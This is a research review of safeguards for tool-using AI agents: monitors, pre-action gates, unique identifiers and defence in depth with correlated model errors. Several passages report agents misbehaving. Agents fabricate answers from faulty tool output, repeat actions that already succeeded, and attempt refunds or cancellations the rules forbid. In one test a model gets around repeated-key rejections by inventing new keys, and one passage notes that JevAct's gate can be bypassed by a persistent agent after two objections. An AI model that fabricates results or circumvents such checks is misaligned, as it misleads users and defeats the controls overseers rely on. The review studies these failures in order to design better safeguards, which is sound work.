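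This method raised the share of completed ToolMaze tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. In a simulated shop, one model completed 55 of 100 faulty tasks instead of 41. These results seem to conflict with Dip and colleagues' finding that the same method left 72.2% of counts wrong.

The difference lies in the kinds of fault. ToolMaze's absurd values tend to break a learned rule, and another tool can often supply the correct value. A wrong count breaks no such rule, and the warnings appeared in only 3.5% of faulty runs. Panthi and Abdelfattah also found that the warnings helped because they listed alternative tools. Without the list, agents did no better than with no warning, and restoring it added 11.4 percentage points. An agent may need a useful next step more than a diagnosis.

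Learned rules work less well on errors their designers didn't have in mind. The system detected about 80% of silent faults in difficult ToolMaze tasks, but about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. It caught most violations in structured values, but only 6 of 27 cases in which plausible text had been corrupted. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, false warnings helped in five and did harm in five.

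Dip and colleagues use learned rules in the same cautious way. SilentGuard withholds a result only if it fails an exact check or breaks a learned rule that has held in about 100 normal examples. No learned rule in their tests had that much support, so SilentGuard only warned when a result broke one. When they withheld results for breaking learned rules anyway, task success was slightly lower (32.1% compared with 33.5%).

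### Comparing an answer with its sources

A harness can also check whether the tool results support the agent's answer. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested a monitor that searches the tool results for the main values in the answer and recalculates simple totals. If the check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. A second language model gives advice while the agent works and checks whether the answer addresses the question. Invented answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%.

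Code was important for the final check. In an early version, a language model alone decided whether an answer was invented. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct.

The monitor helped least when a tool returned only part of the data. Invented answers in those runs fell from 38.3% to 32.1%, and did not fall at all when only the code checks were active. A total calculated from half a sales table is consistent with everything the agent has read, so the monitor can't detect the error without information that rows are missing.

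The tool could often provide this information. Jeffries (*Who Verifies the Tools?*, 2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive whose search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" for 1920. The archive held 4,772, but the tool fetched at most 20. Jeffries gave three recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, either the original text or a version that stated such limits.

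| What the original text left out | Unsupported claims with original text | With clearer text |
|---|---|---|
| The tool searched only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| The list was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| An identifier was for a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

Models acting as verifiers depended on the text just as much. For the first three problems, they accepted a false answer in all 90 tests with the original text and rejected it in all 90 with the clearer text.

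Vigilance therefore worked well here, whereas most models in the main SilentGuard experiment ignored their warnings. One likely reason is that the clearer text usually gave the agent something true to report, such as the full total of 4,772, so it did not have to abstain. Some of the clearer texts also included instructions for the model, and Jeffries did not test the effect of those instructions separately. The cases came from known defects in one system, so the percentages don't show how common such errors are.

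Users asked for the number of a scanned page, but the tool had returned only a document number. Labelling that number in the text, as in "doc:1064", barely helped, and agents still nearly always presented it as a page number. The archive's software would usually have accepted it, because all but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid page numbers for unrelated items. Jeffries concludes that the software has to enforce the difference, for example by rejecting a document number where a page number is required.

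## Experiments that check an action before it happens

A gate examines an agent's proposed action before the program carries it out, and can compare the action with stored records and written rules. Checking what the agent reads, by contrast, does not stop it from sending the wrong refund.

### How a gate works

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The agent receives the airline's rules in a document, but the tools don't enforce them. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a ticket even when the rules forbid it, and report success. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o mini, a small model, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

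Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight, and the agent agrees.

1. The agent writes a cancellation call with the booking number.
2. The harness holds the call and passes it to the gate.
3. The gate looks up the booking in the database, including the fare type, the time of booking, any insurance, and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip.
4. The gate applies the cancellation rule to these facts and returns "allow" or "reject", with a reason for any rejection.
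5. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs as usual. If not, the tool never runs, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result.

The agent can then explain the rule to the customer, try another action the rules permit, or pass the case to a staff member. The gate is ordinary code that doesn't change the database or use a language model.

The gate takes its facts from the database, so a customer's false claims don't affect it. In one task, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without it succeeded in at most 1 of 16.

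### What the airline gates achieved

The main test used four gates and 50 tasks. A run succeeded if the database was correct at the end.

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeat test | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Given the repeat test, the smaller model's gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, success rose only from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

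The result for GPT-5.2 is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat the test. But the gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model still attempted changes that the rules forbid.

The researchers measured how often each gate was right by comparing its blocks with the correct solution to each task. A block counted as wrong if the correct solution included the blocked call.

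| Gate | What it blocks | Blocks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the rules don't allow | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage | Removed bags and wrongly priced baggage changes | 42 | 5% |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain in success. Removing it lowered success by 2 points, while removing any other gate raised success by 3 or 4 points. But a 2-point drop is small for a gate credited with most of a 12-point gain, so the benefit of the whole set is better established than the contribution of each gate. The baggage gate blocked 40 calls that the agent needed to make, which shows that a rule in code can be consistently wrong.

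Correctly blocking an action doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish the task. In one task, the agent failed all five attempts because the same gate blocked it repeatedly.

The gates added little where the tools already enforced their own rules. In the benchmark's online shop, for example, the cancellation tool rejects orders that are no longer pending. The success rate there was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the apparent drop came from a programming mistake that made the gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

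The airline study used the same set of tasks to write the gates and to test them, so the gain could be smaller on new tasks. It also didn't test whether repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. Repetition could help an agent that overlooks a rule, but not one that believes a customer's false story.

### Attaching the rule to the action

A gate can fail if it checks the stage of the conversation instead of the action. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 97 tasks with simulated bank customers, whose identity the agent had to verify before changing anything.

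One version of the agent moved through fixed phases, such as greeting, verification and execution. Code decided the current phase and allowed execution only after verification. But the code could assign the wrong phase, and the agent could then change an account without passing the check. This version also completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent on four of the five models.

Lim and colleagues then attached the same condition directly to the tools that change data. Unauthorised changes fell to 0 of 467, which is unsurprising because the tools could not run without verification. The more useful finding is that task success did not suffer. The check still depends on the verification record, so it gives no protection if an agent verifies the wrong person.

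Written instructions were less dependable. They reduced unauthorised changes only for models that had a problem following the rule in the first place.

### When a fact is missing or the gate breaks

A gate needs facts, and sometimes a fact is missing. Suppose the shop gives refunds only within 30 days, but the order record has no date. A programmer could write the rule in two ways:

- **Prohibition:** block the refund if the order is more than 30 days old.
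- **Precondition:** block the refund until the record shows that the order is at most 30 days old.

The two rules give the same result when the date is known. When it is missing, the prohibition lets the refund through without a warning, but the precondition blocks it. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into gates and, for this reason, favors preconditions for rules about permission and confirmation.

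NOMOS also accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, not from the agent's claims. If the agent writes that Maria has agreed to a refund, the gate still checks her messages for her agreement.

Blocking by default works only if the agent can still obtain the missing fact. The language model that drafted the rules for NOMOS turned "authenticate the user first" into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated. The system's automatic checks found the error and exempted those two tools.

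The gate's code can also crash. Reddy and colleagues chose to let the call through when this happens and record the error, so that a bug in a gate would not block correct actions. This is reasonable for an order lookup, but for a refund it removes the protection without the customer or the agent noticing. For payments and deletions, the harness should hold the action and alert a member of staff. This delays those actions when the gate breaks, but a lost payment may be impossible to recover.

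### Rules that block the wrong thing

Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model makes mistakes when it converts a policy into rules. Their automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of 79 draft rules for the airline and 13% of 53 for the shop. The faulty rules named real tools but could not work properly, for example because they relied on information the tool never receives. In a separate test with all checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function.

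A rule can also run without errors and still be wrong. A telecom company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is when a request is appropriate. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through the gate and counted the calls it would have blocked in successful runs. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

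The replay did not flag every bad rule. The airline lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin but not change their flights. One tool handles both, and the rule against flight changes also blocked upgrades. Staff who review blocked actions could find errors like this one, which a designer may miss when reading the policy.

Even with these faults, the finished gates cut the share of changes that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop tasks, for an agent using a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. These counts come from a separate set of handwritten rules. In much of the original rule-breaking, the agent made several changes after the customer had said "yes" once. If one "yes" may cover all the changes the agent has announced, the airline figure falls from 36.8% to 2.6%.

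The airline agent also made far fewer changes with the gate, 116 compared with 353, but its success rate did not fall. It was 47.6% with the gate and 39.2% without. That gain could be due to chance, but Llama 3.3 70B clearly improved with the same rules, from 22.8% to 46.8%. In the shop, the success rate did not change significantly.

The fall in rule-breaking at the shop is consistent with the airline study, which found gates of little use, because the shop's tools check only some rules, such as whether an order is still pending. They don't check whether the customer agreed to the change, and missing agreement accounted for 84% of NOMOS's blocks in the shop. A gate can therefore be redundant for one rule and necessary for another in the same system. Yu and colleagues work for Corners, the company behind NOMOS, and their results are hard to check independently because Corners has not released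 the code.

Yu and colleagues also compared their gate with a form of vigilance, a second language model that read the whole conversation before each change and decided whether to allow it. In the airline tests, task success did not differ significantly between the two. The second model made 347 decisions over 250 runs and raised the average running time by 74%, while the gate needed microseconds per decision. When a model running on the researchers' own hardware did the checking, the agent completed only 16% of tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the gate. A capable model can therefore enforce written rules about as well as code, but it takes more time and computation, and its reliability depends on which model does the checking.

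### The right action on the wrong record

The airline gates check whether an action is allowed. Refunding the wrong Maria Lopez may also be allowed, so a gate against wrong-record errors has to check whether the target is the intended record. Babu and Indukuri studied this problem with Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two Amazon Nova models. When the models had to act immediately, they chose the wrong record in about a quarter of runs, and most of these errors came from a few kinds of task.

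| Why the target was unclear | Runs with a wrong-record action |
|---|---|
| The right target depended on time, such as which of several meetings | 100% |
| Several targets fitted, and nothing available settled the choice | 100% |
| Two people or items shared a name | 20% |
| The same project name appeared in several systems | 20% |
| Documents had several versions, or accounts or records looked similar | 0% |

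The top two rows account for 65 of the 78 wrong actions. No model could have passed the task in the second row, because the test required an action and counted any action as an error. In the first row, models often moved an internal meeting about a product launch instead of the launch event. When five models fail every run of a task, the wording of the request may be part of the problem. On the remaining tasks, the error rate was about 6%.

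When the model was given a list of possible targets, the error rate stayed at 26%. Wrong-record actions were eliminated by a rule that let the agent proceed only if the best match was well supported and clearly better than the second-best match. Otherwise, the agent had to ask or stop. No code enforced this rule. The models followed instructions to compare the candidates, so the result is better evidence for vigilance with permission to stop than for structural redundancy.

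The agent also stopped far too often, holding back in 60 to 66% of runs even though a correct target existed. In some of those runs, a short answer from the user would have let the action go ahead, but each test ended when the agent asked its question.

The error rates are weak evidence of how agents would perform in real work, because Babu and Indukuri made the tasks confusing on purpose and each task involved only a single decision. A real agent could often look up more information before acting.

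Code could do part of this job for Maria's refund. The harness would hold the refund only if a search for her name returned two customers and her email address didn't identify which one she was.

A stricter rule allows actions only on targets the user has named. Yu and colleagues tested such rules as a defence against attacks and measured their effect on ordinary work. Success fell only from 75% to 70% in travel tasks, but from 90.5% to 14.3% in tasks on the chat service Slack, because those often involve finding a channel or link in a message and then using it. The rule suits refunds better, since the customer usually says what to refund.

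### Short labels and long identifiers

Short labels are easier to copy than long random identifiers, but a wrong one usually belongs to another record. Short numbers can also match unrelated numbers in the conversation. In one NOMOS test, a user asked to have file 11 deleted, and the gate wrongly refused. The agent then deleted file 1, which the gate allowed because the request contained a "1" that the user had written only to number a list.

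Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, tested how repeated labels affect how models file records. A model received 48 records in random order and had to sort them into a structure with several levels, such as customer, order, shipment and package. Labels could repeat, so two customers might each have an order called "o30". Models often kept the data but filed it in the wrong place. In one test, Gemma 4 12B preserved 97% of the values but put only 53% in the right position.

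The researchers then gave every order, shipment and package its own label. The table shows the results for 24 sets of records.

| Model | Records filed in another valid place | Records outside the required structure | Sets with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 111 → 8 | 0 → 81 | 0 → 3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 91 → 36 | 59 → 25 | 0 → 7 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 5 → 0 | 333 → 558 | 3 → 0 |

A second structure had the same number of levels but different group sizes. With this structure, the number of records filed in another valid place fell to zero for all three models. None of them produced a perfect set, however, because they still left out records or put them outside the structure.

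Qwen's results are more encouraging than the count of perfect sets suggests, because unique labels made many of its silent errors detectable, even though they didn't make its output correct. A record filed under the wrong customer can look normal when labels repeat. If every label is unique, the same mistake can create a combination that doesn't exist, such as one customer's order under another customer, which a program can detect.

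Repeated labels also caused problems with real data. Models made more mistakes when the researchers replaced the trip identifiers in Boston transit records with short labels such as "t1" and "t2", which repeated from route to route. In many of the additional errors, a model put a record under a trip with the same label on another route.

All three small models made no mistakes in either structure when the researchers sorted the records first and had the models write each record's full position beside it. Larger models made far fewer mistakes from the start. A simple program does this task correctly every time, so a designer has no reason to use a model unless the work also requires judgement.

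A harness could combine the advantages of short and long identifiers by giving each order an agent retrieves a temporary label of three random letters. If 20 of the 17,576 possible labels are in use, a random wrong label matches another order about once in 900 cases. The label is also easy to copy and less likely than "1" to appear elsewhere in the conversation.

### Formats that force an answer

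Structure can hide an error when it requires an answer to look complete. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested a strict output format that restricted the models to text fitting the required structure. With this format, Ministral's perfect sets in the second structure rose from 0 to 24 out of 24.

The strict format made Gemma's errors harder to see. Without it, 14 of Gemma's 24 outputs for the first structure were visibly malformed because the model had closed a group too early. With it, 13 of those 14 outputs were well formed but lacked half of the records. For the second structure, 23 of 24 outputs lacked half of the records. When the format also required the correct number of top-level groups, every output was perfect. This worked because the number was already available in the input.

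Required fields can cause a similar problem. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a check that rejects calls to tools that don't exist, calls with unknown or missing fields, and values of the wrong type. It rejected all 322 invalid calls that ten models made when given prompts designed to provoke such calls. But it would also reject an honest call that omits a required email address the agent doesn't have, and accept a call with an invented address, so the format still needs an "unknown" option.

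A value can also fit the format without making sense. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* describes an agent that created an address record with the text of a message in place of the street. It isn't clear that a required field caused this error, but a rule that accepts any text could not have stopped it.

### Keys for repeated requests

An idempotency key is a request number that lets a payment program detect a retry. If the program receives the same key twice, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again.

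*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* examined agents that write code to use simulated services such as a shop. Sometimes a block of code failed after part of it had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the code and tried again. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent then did something harmful, and in 20 of those 30 it repeated an action that had already succeeded.

Keys didn't help when the model had to supply them. The researchers replayed 17 of these cases with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The agent caused harm in 6 cases without keys, in 5 when the harness enforced them, and in 7 when the harness also blocked every change made without a key. These differences are too small to mean much. The model usually treated a retry as a new action and gave it a new key. In another version of the test, the harness rejected three repeated actions because their keys were already in use, and each time the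 model got around the rejection by choosing a new key.

This was a small test of one model, but *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* cites another study in which agents created new keys in 29 of 66 recoveries. A key can't show that a new call has the same purpose as an old one, so a model that has rewritten its code has to recognise this itself.

The harness could instead calculate the key from the content of the call, so that identical calls always have the same key. In the recorded cases, this would have matched 96 of 113 harmful repeated changes. But it would also have matched 250 changes that the task required, across 30 cases. For example, after emptying a shopping cart, an agent may need to add the same product again. The researchers only compared recorded calls, so they don't know how an agent would respond if the harness blocked a call.

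If the harness instead creates one key for each intended refund, it has to identify which requests are for the same refund. For the kettle, the order number and the item may be enough, because the shop should refund it only once. But if Maria reports one broken mug on Monday and another on Tuesday, the two correct refunds have the same order number, product and amount. The shop then needs a separate identifier for each mug, or its protection against double refunds will block the second refund.

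## Defence in depth: when two safeguards are better than one

A gate can block a forbidden refund and a model can detect a strange one, so a designer may want both. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means using several safeguards in a row so that each can stop errors the others let through. How much a second safeguard adds depends on how often it catches errors that the first one misses.

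### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose a structural check misses a share m₁ of errors and the model misses a share m₂. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, the share of errors that gets past both is m₁ × m₂.

For example, suppose 1,000 refunds each contain a silent error. The check misses 10% and lets 100 through. The model, tested alone on all 1,000, misses 40%. If the misses are independent, the model also misses 40% of the remaining 100, and 40 wrong refunds go out.

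But 40% is an average over all errors, and the model's help matters only for the errors the check missed. The correct formula is m₁ × c, where c is the model's miss rate among those errors.

| Model's miss rate among the 100 errors the check missed | Wrong refunds that go out | Reduction due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (independent misses) | 40 | 60% |
| 90% (both miss the same errors) | 90 | 10% |
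| 10% (each catches what the other misses) | 10 | 90% |

The model can miss 400 of the 1,000 errors overall in all three cases, so testing each safeguard separately wouldn't show which case applies. The second row is realistic if the check mostly misses refunds to the other Maria Lopez, because these contain nothing unusual for the model to detect either. The third row is realistic if the check mostly misses errors that no programmer anticipated but any reader would find strange.

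Two safeguards can miss the same errors even if neither influences the other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this for computer programs in 1985. Suppose that half of 1,000 errors are easy to catch and half are hard. The check misses 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones, and the model misses 10% and 70%. The averages are still 10% and 40%, but 1 easy error and 63 hard ones get past both safeguards. That total of 64 is higher than the 40 we would get by multiplying the averages.

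Measuring c takes a lot of data. If 20 in 1,000 refunds contain an error and the check misses 10% of them, only two errors per 1,000 refunds reach the model unflagged. Collecting 100 such errors would take about 50,000 refunds. Planting errors reduces the number of refunds needed but makes the measurement less realistic. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability required of software that people's lives depend on.

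A second safeguard also adds false alarms. If the check wrongly stops 1% of correct refunds and the model wrongly stops 5%, together they stop up to 6%. A designer could block a refund only when both safeguards flag it, but then an error gets through whenever either one misses it.

### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several safeguards at once. The software researchers Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one type of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the online shop, a faulty import might attach Maria's email address to another customer's order. The check would then pass because the addresses match, and the model would be relying on the same wrong record.

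The beta-factor model, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear plants, is a simple way to include such events in a calculation. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a common cause and disable every copy. If each of two identical components fails with probability Q, the probability that both fail is approximately

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

Suppose Q is 1% and β is 10%. The common-cause term is 0.1% and the independent term is 0.008%, so both components fail about 0.11% of the time. If all failures were independent, the figure would be 0.01%, about eleven times lower. Adding a third identical component would reduce the result only to about 0.10%, because the common-cause term stays the same. Once common causes dominate, removing one of them reduces the failure rate more than adding another copy.

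The model suits identical components, such as two pumps or two copies of one language model. A check digit and a language model have different miss rates and weaknesses, so it makes more sense to estimate c directly for that pair.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and the computer uses the answer that most of the programs give. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals came from a threatening missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, which ran it on a million more.

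The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But in 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests. In two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

The programs often failed together because students had misunderstood the same thing. For example, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and several students checked for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault the researchers had analysed by then affected programs from both universities.

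The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson conclude only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some systems need only to detect errors, and don't need a majority of versions to be correct. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed. Such a system fails only when both programs are wrong in the same way.

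Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake, which appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents.

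Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program was about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared the same fault.

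### How often language models share mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

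The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model misses an error that the first one missed. It matters most when a system treats agreement as evidence of correctness, because such a system will not flag the same mistake made by both models.

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing two accurate models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will be independent.

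Later studies of other tasks found similar overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to select it.

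*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some overlap is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction, but this affects human forecasts too.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the theoretical benefit of voting remains for computer code, using 12 models and 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five 44%. The figure fell below 30% when all the programs in a group came from the same model. Asking the models to be creative made little difference.

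In this study, stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models resembled each other more. Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs fail the same tests more often than expected from their failure rates. The studies also used different tasks and models, so it is unclear whether progress in AI will make shared mistakes more or less of a problem.

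### A second model or a check

These results affect the choice between a second model as reviewer and a check written in code. Suppose an agent misses 40% of the silent errors in its own work, and its designer can add one of two safeguards. The numbers here are invented.

| Added safeguard | Misses when tested on all errors | Misses among errors the agent missed | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
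| A second language model | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| A check in code | 50% | 50% | 20% |

On its own, a structural check is worse than a second model, but it adds more when combined with the agent because it is just as likely to catch an error the agent missed as any other error. A check digit rejects an invalid number such as 44712 even if it looks plausible, while a second model reading the same transcript may accept it for the same reasons the agent did. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used models to grade other models. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given.

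A model reviewer does better with evidence that the agent didn't have, as the experiments on ignored filters showed. It can also catch errors that no code covers, so a model and a coded check may each be the best safeguard to pair with the other.

A gate written in code is not automatically independent of the agent it checks, though. As the NOMOS tests showed, a language model can misread a policy when it turns the policy into a gate. An agent using the same model may misread the policy in the same way, and then the gate won't catch the error.

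### Reason's barriers

The best-known image of defence in depth comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up and let a hazard through. For Maria's refund, the slices might be a clear order list, a careful model, a gate and a daily review by staff.

Enough slices would stop almost anything if their holes were independent, but in Reason's account, holes in different slices can share a cause. He distinguishes active failures, such as a nurse picking up the wrong drug, from latent conditions, such as understaffing or bad design, which can exist for years before they contribute to an accident. A latent condition can open holes in several slices at once.

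### Perrow and Sagan on the dangers of redundancy

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safeguards can cause accidents because they make a system more complex, which lets its parts interact in more ways that nobody foresaw. One of his examples is the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit. In 1966, a metal plate that its designers had added as a safety feature came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. Perrow thought the danger was greatest in systems that also move too fast for people to step in, as many agents do.

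The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the 1960s, the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether the base was still there if contact was lost. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with nuclear weapons on board. Sagan argues that if it had hit the base, the loss of both the radar and the bomber could have looked like a Soviet attack, so the bomber could have contributed to the kind of false alarm it was there to prevent.

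Sagan added three further objections, partly in a 2004 article on guards at nuclear sites.

- **Hidden faults:** a backup can conceal the failure of the main component, so nobody repairs it until the backup fails too.
- **Reduced effort:** people who know that others are also checking may check less carefully.
- **Greater risk-taking:** people may use up the added safety by taking more risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which managers launched in unusually cold weather partly because they trusted a backup seal.

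All three could apply to the shop. A gate that silently corrects malformed requests would hide a rise in the agent's mistakes. Staff might stop reading the refunds, or the owner might raise the agent's limit from £50 to £5,000 because there is now a gate.

These objections show how redundancy can backfire, but not how often it does. Researchers such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have overlapping checks and very few accidents. They chose these organisations partly for their good safety records, so their work shows that redundancy can succeed but not that it usually will.

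Designers can also address each objection directly. A one-line comparison of two email addresses adds far less complexity than a second agent with its own tools. If every safeguard logs what it stops, designers can spot a hidden fault when rejections rise. Reviewers can submit their answers before seeing anyone else's. An owner can wait to raise the refund limit until tests show how many errors still get through.

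### A personal assistant with thousands of checks

A working AI system provides some support for Perrow's and Sagan's objections. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting notes and sending its owner a daily summary. It had 4,286 unit tests, each checking a small piece of code, and 827 further checks of rules and settings. It still had 22 silent incidents in eight weeks, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days.

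In one incident, an invalid character caused a request to fail, and a program stored the error messages in place of excerpts from the owner's notes. The language model treated these messages as news and wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. The assistant sent this analysis to its owner as an ordinary summary. One small change prevented a repeat: error messages now go to a separate channel.

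Wu estimates that a person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. According to a review of the first 15 incidents, the existing checks could not have fully caught any of them in advance. In 12 cases, the checks missed the problem because nobody had thought of that type of failure. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

The zero is weak evidence of how useful the checks were. Wu included only incidents during which every automatic indicator looked normal, which excluded any error the checks caught in time. Wu also ran the system and classified the incidents with the help of an AI model, without independent reviewers. The study is better evidence of how the remaining errors got through and of the value of a different kind of safeguard, since the person reading the summaries caught many errors that thousands of checks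 had missed.

Several incidents match the theoretical objections closely:

- **Hidden faults:** 67 checks ran for months without testing anything, because the program looked for their code in the wrong field. Each one reported success.
- **Common cause:** an automatic tool inserted the same faulty line into eight jobs. A safeguard that let jobs continue after an error then skipped the new validation in all eight.
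- **Complexity:** a program added to keep settings consistent caused three incidents itself.

Wu found the empty checks by deliberately breaking a rule and seeing that no alarm went off. Wu now tests every new check this way and tries to remove an old mechanism before adding a new one. Incidents became less frequent after the second change, but other improvements happened at the same time.

### A gate that combines code and a model

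*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests both safeguards together in a system called JevAct. Before an agent changes a record, code computes facts from earlier tool results, such as how long ago the customer booked a flight. A separate model then answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to the change. JevAct counts a "no" only if the model gives it a probability of at least 95%. The agent can revise a rejected action, but after two objections its next attempt runs unchecked, so JevAct delays a persistent agent but doesn't stop it.

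The table shows GPT-4.1's results from one attempt at each of 50 airline tasks of the same type that Reddy and colleagues used.

| Safeguard | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Model's answers only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |

These results allow a rough test of whether the two safeguards work independently. Code alone cut failures from 50% to 32%, leaving 64% of them. The model alone left 86%. If the two were independent, about 27.5% of tasks (50% × 0.64 × 0.86) would still have failed with both in place. The actual figure was 28%, which fits well. But the difference between code alone and both safeguards was only two tasks, so the data would also fit a large overlap in the failures they prevent.

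The two safeguards probably share a blind spot. In another test from the same study, 42 of 101 incorrect changes broke none of the rules the model was asked about, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the customer's request. The code enforces the same policy, so it would probably miss most of these changes too. A better judge wouldn't help unless it was also asked different questions.

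The benefit also depended on the agent. When gpt-oss-120b was the agent, sending changes back at random helped as much as the full gate, so the second attempt mattered more than the checking. On telecom tasks, the full system improved all eight models tested, partly by stopping them from giving up too early. That gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

### Whether agents become less careful

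People can over-rely on automatic checks, and Sagan's second objection implies that agents might too. Nobody seems to have measured whether an agent notices fewer errors when it knows that a gate will check its actions, so the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

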